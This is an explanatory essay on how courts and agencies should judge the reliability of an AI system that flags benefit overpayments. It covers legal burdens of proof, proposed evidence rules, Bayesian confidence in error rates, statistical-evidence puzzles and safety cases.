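Suppose the system reads the file of a claimant called Ruth and concludes that the agency overpaid her because she hid some earnings. The agency prosecutes her for fraud, with the system's output as its main evidence.

In England and Wales, the agency could submit the output without mentioning any of the tests, because the court would presume that the computer was working. Ruth would have to show that it may not have been. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a low hurdle in principle, and adds that once a defendant clears it, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the source is reliable. The outside study might be enough for Ruth, but only if she hears of it. Prosecutors must disclose material that could help the defence, but they may not think a study of another agency's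 files qualifies. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, wants prosecutors to acknowledge that the errors of probabilistic technology are important evidence for the defence.

Even with the study, Ruth could have trouble with the wording of the presumption, which is that the computer was *working properly*. Marshall and colleagues think it unrealistic to ask whether even ordinary software "works", since every large program contains bugs that appear only with certain inputs. An AI system can also give a wrong answer without any bug, so a court that read "working properly" literally could leave the presumption in place for a system that gets 12 files in 100 wrong.

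If the redrafted Rule 707 were in force, an American court would exclude the output unless the agency showed that it was more likely than not reliable. The agency would also have to give Ruth notice and ordinarily call an expert. The pilot would help the agency because it used the agency's own files. The outside study would hurt the agency because it was the only test that neither the vendor nor the agency ran. The draft sets no maximum error rate, so two judges could reasonably disagree about whether to admit the output.

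Without an expert, the agency would almost certainly lose the argument, and it might struggle to get the information an expert needs. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that makers of proprietary tools are reluctant to reveal their methods, while a hearing on reliability would probably require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data. A vendor might instead argue that its product is ordinary software and so falls outside the rule. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the experts who advised the rules committee in October struggled to distinguish ordinary software from the tools the rule would cover.

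An error rate across all files is also the wrong figure for judging Ruth. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 files contain an overpayment and the system finds 36 of them. If its overall error rate is 3%, it makes 30 errors, of which 4 are missed overpayments and 26 are false flags. That means 42% of its 62 flags are wrong. At the agency's 5% limit, it would produce 46 false flags, and more than half of the people it flagged would owe nothing. The agency could reasonably use such a system to choose which files a clerk should read, but a flag alone wouldn't meet even the civil standard of proof.

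### Putting the system into use

If the agency were federal and only wanted to start using the system, the pilot would probably count as the realistic test that M-25-21 requires. The agency would still have to measure its clerks' error rate for the impact assessment. An official could then accept the risk and sign, despite the outside study.

A statistician would ask how sure the managers need to be. Suppose they judge that using an inadequate system would do nine times as much harm as going without an adequate one, because a wrongful demand can ruin someone. The decision threshold is then 90%, well above the 67% in the contract example. The confidence figures from earlier fall on both sides of it:

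| Evidence | Assumption | Confidence in the 5% limit | Decision at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot only | All error rates equally likely beforehand | 96% | Deploy |
| Pilot only | Manager expected about 8% errors | 54% | Withhold |
| Pilot only | Manager was 50% sure of an error rate of 1% or less | 92% | Deploy |
| Pilot only | The same, with a 5% doubt that the results are independent | 80% | Withhold |
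| Pilot and outside study | Each outside file counts as one-tenth of a local one | 70% | Withhold |
| All three tests | Vendor's and outside files both count as one-tenth | 86% | Withhold |
| All three tests | Every file counts fully | 87% | Withhold |
| All three tests | Vendor's files count fully, outside files as one-tenth | Over 99% | Deploy |

If the managers look only at the pilot, the answer depends on the prior. With the conservative method, the 60 clean files bring a manager to 90% confidence only if she starts out at least 43% sure that the error rate is no more than 1%.

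Once they admit the outside study, its weight matters most. With a uniform prior and without the vendor's test, confidence drops below 90% if each outside file counts for more than about 3% of a local one. At that weight, all 200 outside files count as roughly six local ones. By the earlier formula, a weight that low makes sense only if the error rates of two offices typically differ by about 13 percentage points. A manager who wants to deploy based on the pilot therefore has to explain why the outside study is almost irrelevant.

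The agency might have such an explanation if most of the outside errors were on handwritten claims, which it never receives. Leaving those files out and counting the rest fully gave 88%. Eight more clean files from its own office would raise that above 90%, and marking them would take less than two hours.

### What a burden supplies and what a measurement supplies

| Approach | Decision | Outcome | What could change it |
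|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption that computers work | Use the output against Ruth | Court admits it | Ruth finds the outside study, and the court treats errors as a malfunction |
| Redrafted Rule 707 | Use the output against Ruth | Court excludes it without an expert; uncertain with one | The judge's view of the outside study |
| M-25-21 | Start using the system | Agency may, once it has measured its clerks and an official has signed | The official's view of acceptable risk |
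| 90% decision threshold | Start using the system | Withhold on most assumptions | The prior, and the weight on each outside source |

A burden of proof settles a case even if nobody has tested the system, whereas a statistician with no test results could report only a prior. The burden also gives the party who bears it a reason to look for evidence. The agency holds the files and has a contract with the vendor, so it can test the system far more cheaply than Ruth can. Rule 707 would give the agency a reason to do so, while the presumption leaves the testing to Ruth.

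A judge lacks a way to tell how much a test should change anyone's mind. If a system's error rate is either 1% or 5%, 60 independent clean files multiply the odds that it is 1% by almost 12, whichever side presents them. That calculation requires someone to choose a prior, decide what error rate to tolerate, and check that the files resemble the ones the system will read. A statistician can help with that check, but the agency or its regulator has to decide what error rate is tolerable.

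### Whether a percentage can decide a case

Lawyers have long been uneasy about verdicts that rest on a percentage. In the gatecrasher problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. Nobody kept the tickets, and the organisers sue one spectator at random. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, so on the usual reading of the civil standard, he should lose. Almost everyone finds that unjust. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

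The blue-bus problem grew out of *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a bus forced a woman to swerve into a parked car at night. The highest court in Massachusetts held that, to win, she needed more evidence than the fact that the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. In the version scholars now discuss, a blue bus causes the accident and one company owns 80% of the blue buses in town.

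Some people would hold the company liable on the percentage alone. If the buses are equally dangerous, a court that always did so would be right 80% of the time. But the company would then pay for every accident involving an unidentified blue bus and its rivals would pay for none, so the rivals would have less reason to drive carefully. Injured people would also have less reason to look for a witness.

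David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that a witness's testimony differs from a market share because it is *sensitive* to the truth. If the bus had belonged to a rival, a witness would probably have said so, but the company would still have owned 80% of the buses. Cheng compares how probable the evidence is under each side's account. The 80% share is equally probable under both, so it favours neither. This comparison gives the verdict most people want only if courts have a reason to keep the share out of the prior, where a statistician would naturally put it.

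The objection has little force against an error rate that the agency uses to decide whether to deploy the system, because the managers want to know how often the system will be wrong over thousands of files.

How to treat the flag against Ruth depends on why the system raised it. If it found a payslip that she hadn't declared, the flag resembles a witness's evidence, and the share of such flags that are wrong measures how reliable the witness is. Courts convict on DNA matches, which are statistical in the same way. But if the system flagged her because overpayments are common in her district, she is being judged by what others did, like the rodeo spectator. Robodebt's averaging had this defect even though it used each person's own tax records, because it gave the same fortnightly figure for someone who earned a sum in half a year and someone who earned it evenly over the whole year.

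The agency can check this by editing a copy of Ruth's file so that the payslip matches what she declared. If the flag remains, it probably had little to do with her earnings. If it disappears, it was at least responding to the relevant mismatch, though by the earlier arithmetic such flags could still be wrong almost half the time.

A weaker version of the objection does apply to deployment. Srivastava and Sah would allow a deployment only if confidence in the decision exceeds a threshold set beforehand according to the stakes. They compare this confidence to "beyond reasonable doubt", which they read as a bar that the evidence must clear, not a probability that the system is good. On that view, even a high accuracy figure from the hospital that let its clinicians use the model as they liked can't support a confident decision, because nobody can trace what produced it. The point is fair, but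 they have not yet worked out how to calculate confidence, so for now the managers would have to judge it themselves.

### A burden that a test result discharges

A regulator can put the burden of proof on whoever wants a system approved and announce in advance which test result will meet it. The US Election Assistance Commission did this for voting machines in its 2005 guidelines. Testers used Wald's sequential test to distinguish a machine that misreads one ballot position (a place where a voter can make a mark) in 10 million from one that misreads one in 500,000. A machine passed if it read about 1.55 million positions without a mistake, and vendors could not substitute persuasion for a passing result.

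A similar rule for document readers might demand 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. The agency's vendor has already met it, because 60 files read without error give an upper bound of 4.9%, and the outside study would not count. The rule must therefore specify which tests count. Otherwise a vendor can choose easy files, run several pilots and submit the best, or keep testing until the upper bound falls below 5%. To prevent this, the regulator could have someone else draw and mark the files, and require vendors to register every trial before it starts. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a related concern that the first draft of Rule 707 would encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial.

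The number of files depends on the error limit, not the size of the firm, which is hard on small vendors. At ten minutes a file, 59 clean files take about ten hours to mark. Testing for a limit of one error in 1,000 would take about 3,000 files and 500 hours. A start-up with one customer could not spread that work over a hundred customers, as a large vendor could.

### Disclosure that shifts the burden

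In November 2020, Marshall and colleagues sent the Ministry of Justice a proposal that starts with disclosure rather than a pass mark. When someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds, the party relying on it would first hand over its logs of known errors, records of changes, security standards and any relevant audits. The challenger would not have to identify the fault they suspect, which no sub-postmaster could have done. If the documents showed a worrying number of defects, a specific relevant one, or poor control over the system, the party relying on the evidence would have to prove that none of this might have affected it.

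The American committee's working draft on deepfakes reverses this order. According to Furman, a party who says that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. That order makes some sense for a video, because anyone can allege a fake, and a person who appears in the video may be able to prove they were elsewhere. It would not help Ruth, who knows what she declared but nothing about the software.

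Marshall and colleagues expect the first round of disclosure to be easy for a professionally managed system, because its operator keeps these records anyway. For off-the-shelf software, they would accept the version number and the published release notes. This is probably right for accounting software but optimistic for AI. A small charity that uses a hosted AI tool may not know which version answered its question last March, and release notes that list repaired bugs don't show how often a model misreads a payslip. For AI, the duty should cover test results for the version in use, including bad ones. In Ruth's case, the agency or the vendor would then have to disclose the outside study if either had a copy.

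The Post Office showed how a party can resist such a duty. When sub-postmasters sued it as a group, its solicitors questioned whether Horizon's log of known errors existed. Its barrister then called the log a "red herring", and the Post Office later argued that it had no power to disclose it. It also released 218,000 other error records only two weeks before the two sides' experts had to exchange reports. A party could also avoid keeping a log at all. The proposal deals with that fairly well, because missing records would ordinarily suggest poor management, and a party that can't show control over its system would have to prove its evidence reliable. The proposal does less about the late release of many documents, beyond calling for the parties to cooperate and agree on a usable format. A court would need to add a firm deadline. The EU has a stronger sanction, which is to presume a defect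 when a maker disobeys a disclosure order.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and some newer standards for autonomous vehicles call for them. In the method that Bloomfield and colleagues use, the writer starts with the main claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can directly support or refute each one. At each step, the writer also has to explain why the narrower claims together are enough to establish the broader one.

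The agency's main claim would be that the system errs on at most 5% of the files it will read next year. Under it might come these:

- The 60 pilot files resemble next year's files.
- The clerk who marked them recognised every error.
- Sixty clean files are enough to support the 5% limit.
- The outside study's errors came from handwritten claims, which the agency doesn't receive.
- The agency will retest the system whenever the vendor changes it.

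A safety case improves most on a single confidence figure in the fourth claim. There, the writer has to list the outside study as a reason to think the main claim is false and then answer it, instead of quietly giving it a low weight.

A confidence figure can also reflect doubts that the tests can't resolve. Suppose a manager is 92% confident in the system based on the pilot, but sees a 5% chance that new claim forms next spring will make the pilot irrelevant. In the worst case, where the system always fails on the new forms, her guaranteed confidence is 95% of 92%, or about 87%. That is below a threshold of 90%, so she should withhold the system or plan another test for the spring.

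A full safety case can be expensive. The report by Bloomfield and colleagues is 135 pages long and contains only templates, which they describe as scaffolding for the user's own reasoning. A small vendor would probably have to hire a specialist. For a document reader that only suggests files for clerks to check, a few pages should be enough, if the regulator will accept them.

The writer of a safety case can also argue towards a conclusion that everyone already holds. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had treated the safety case largely as paperwork, and it missed the danger.

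Bloomfield and colleagues suggest resisting this by developing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. At the agency, the obvious person to write it is the manager who doesn't want to buy the system.
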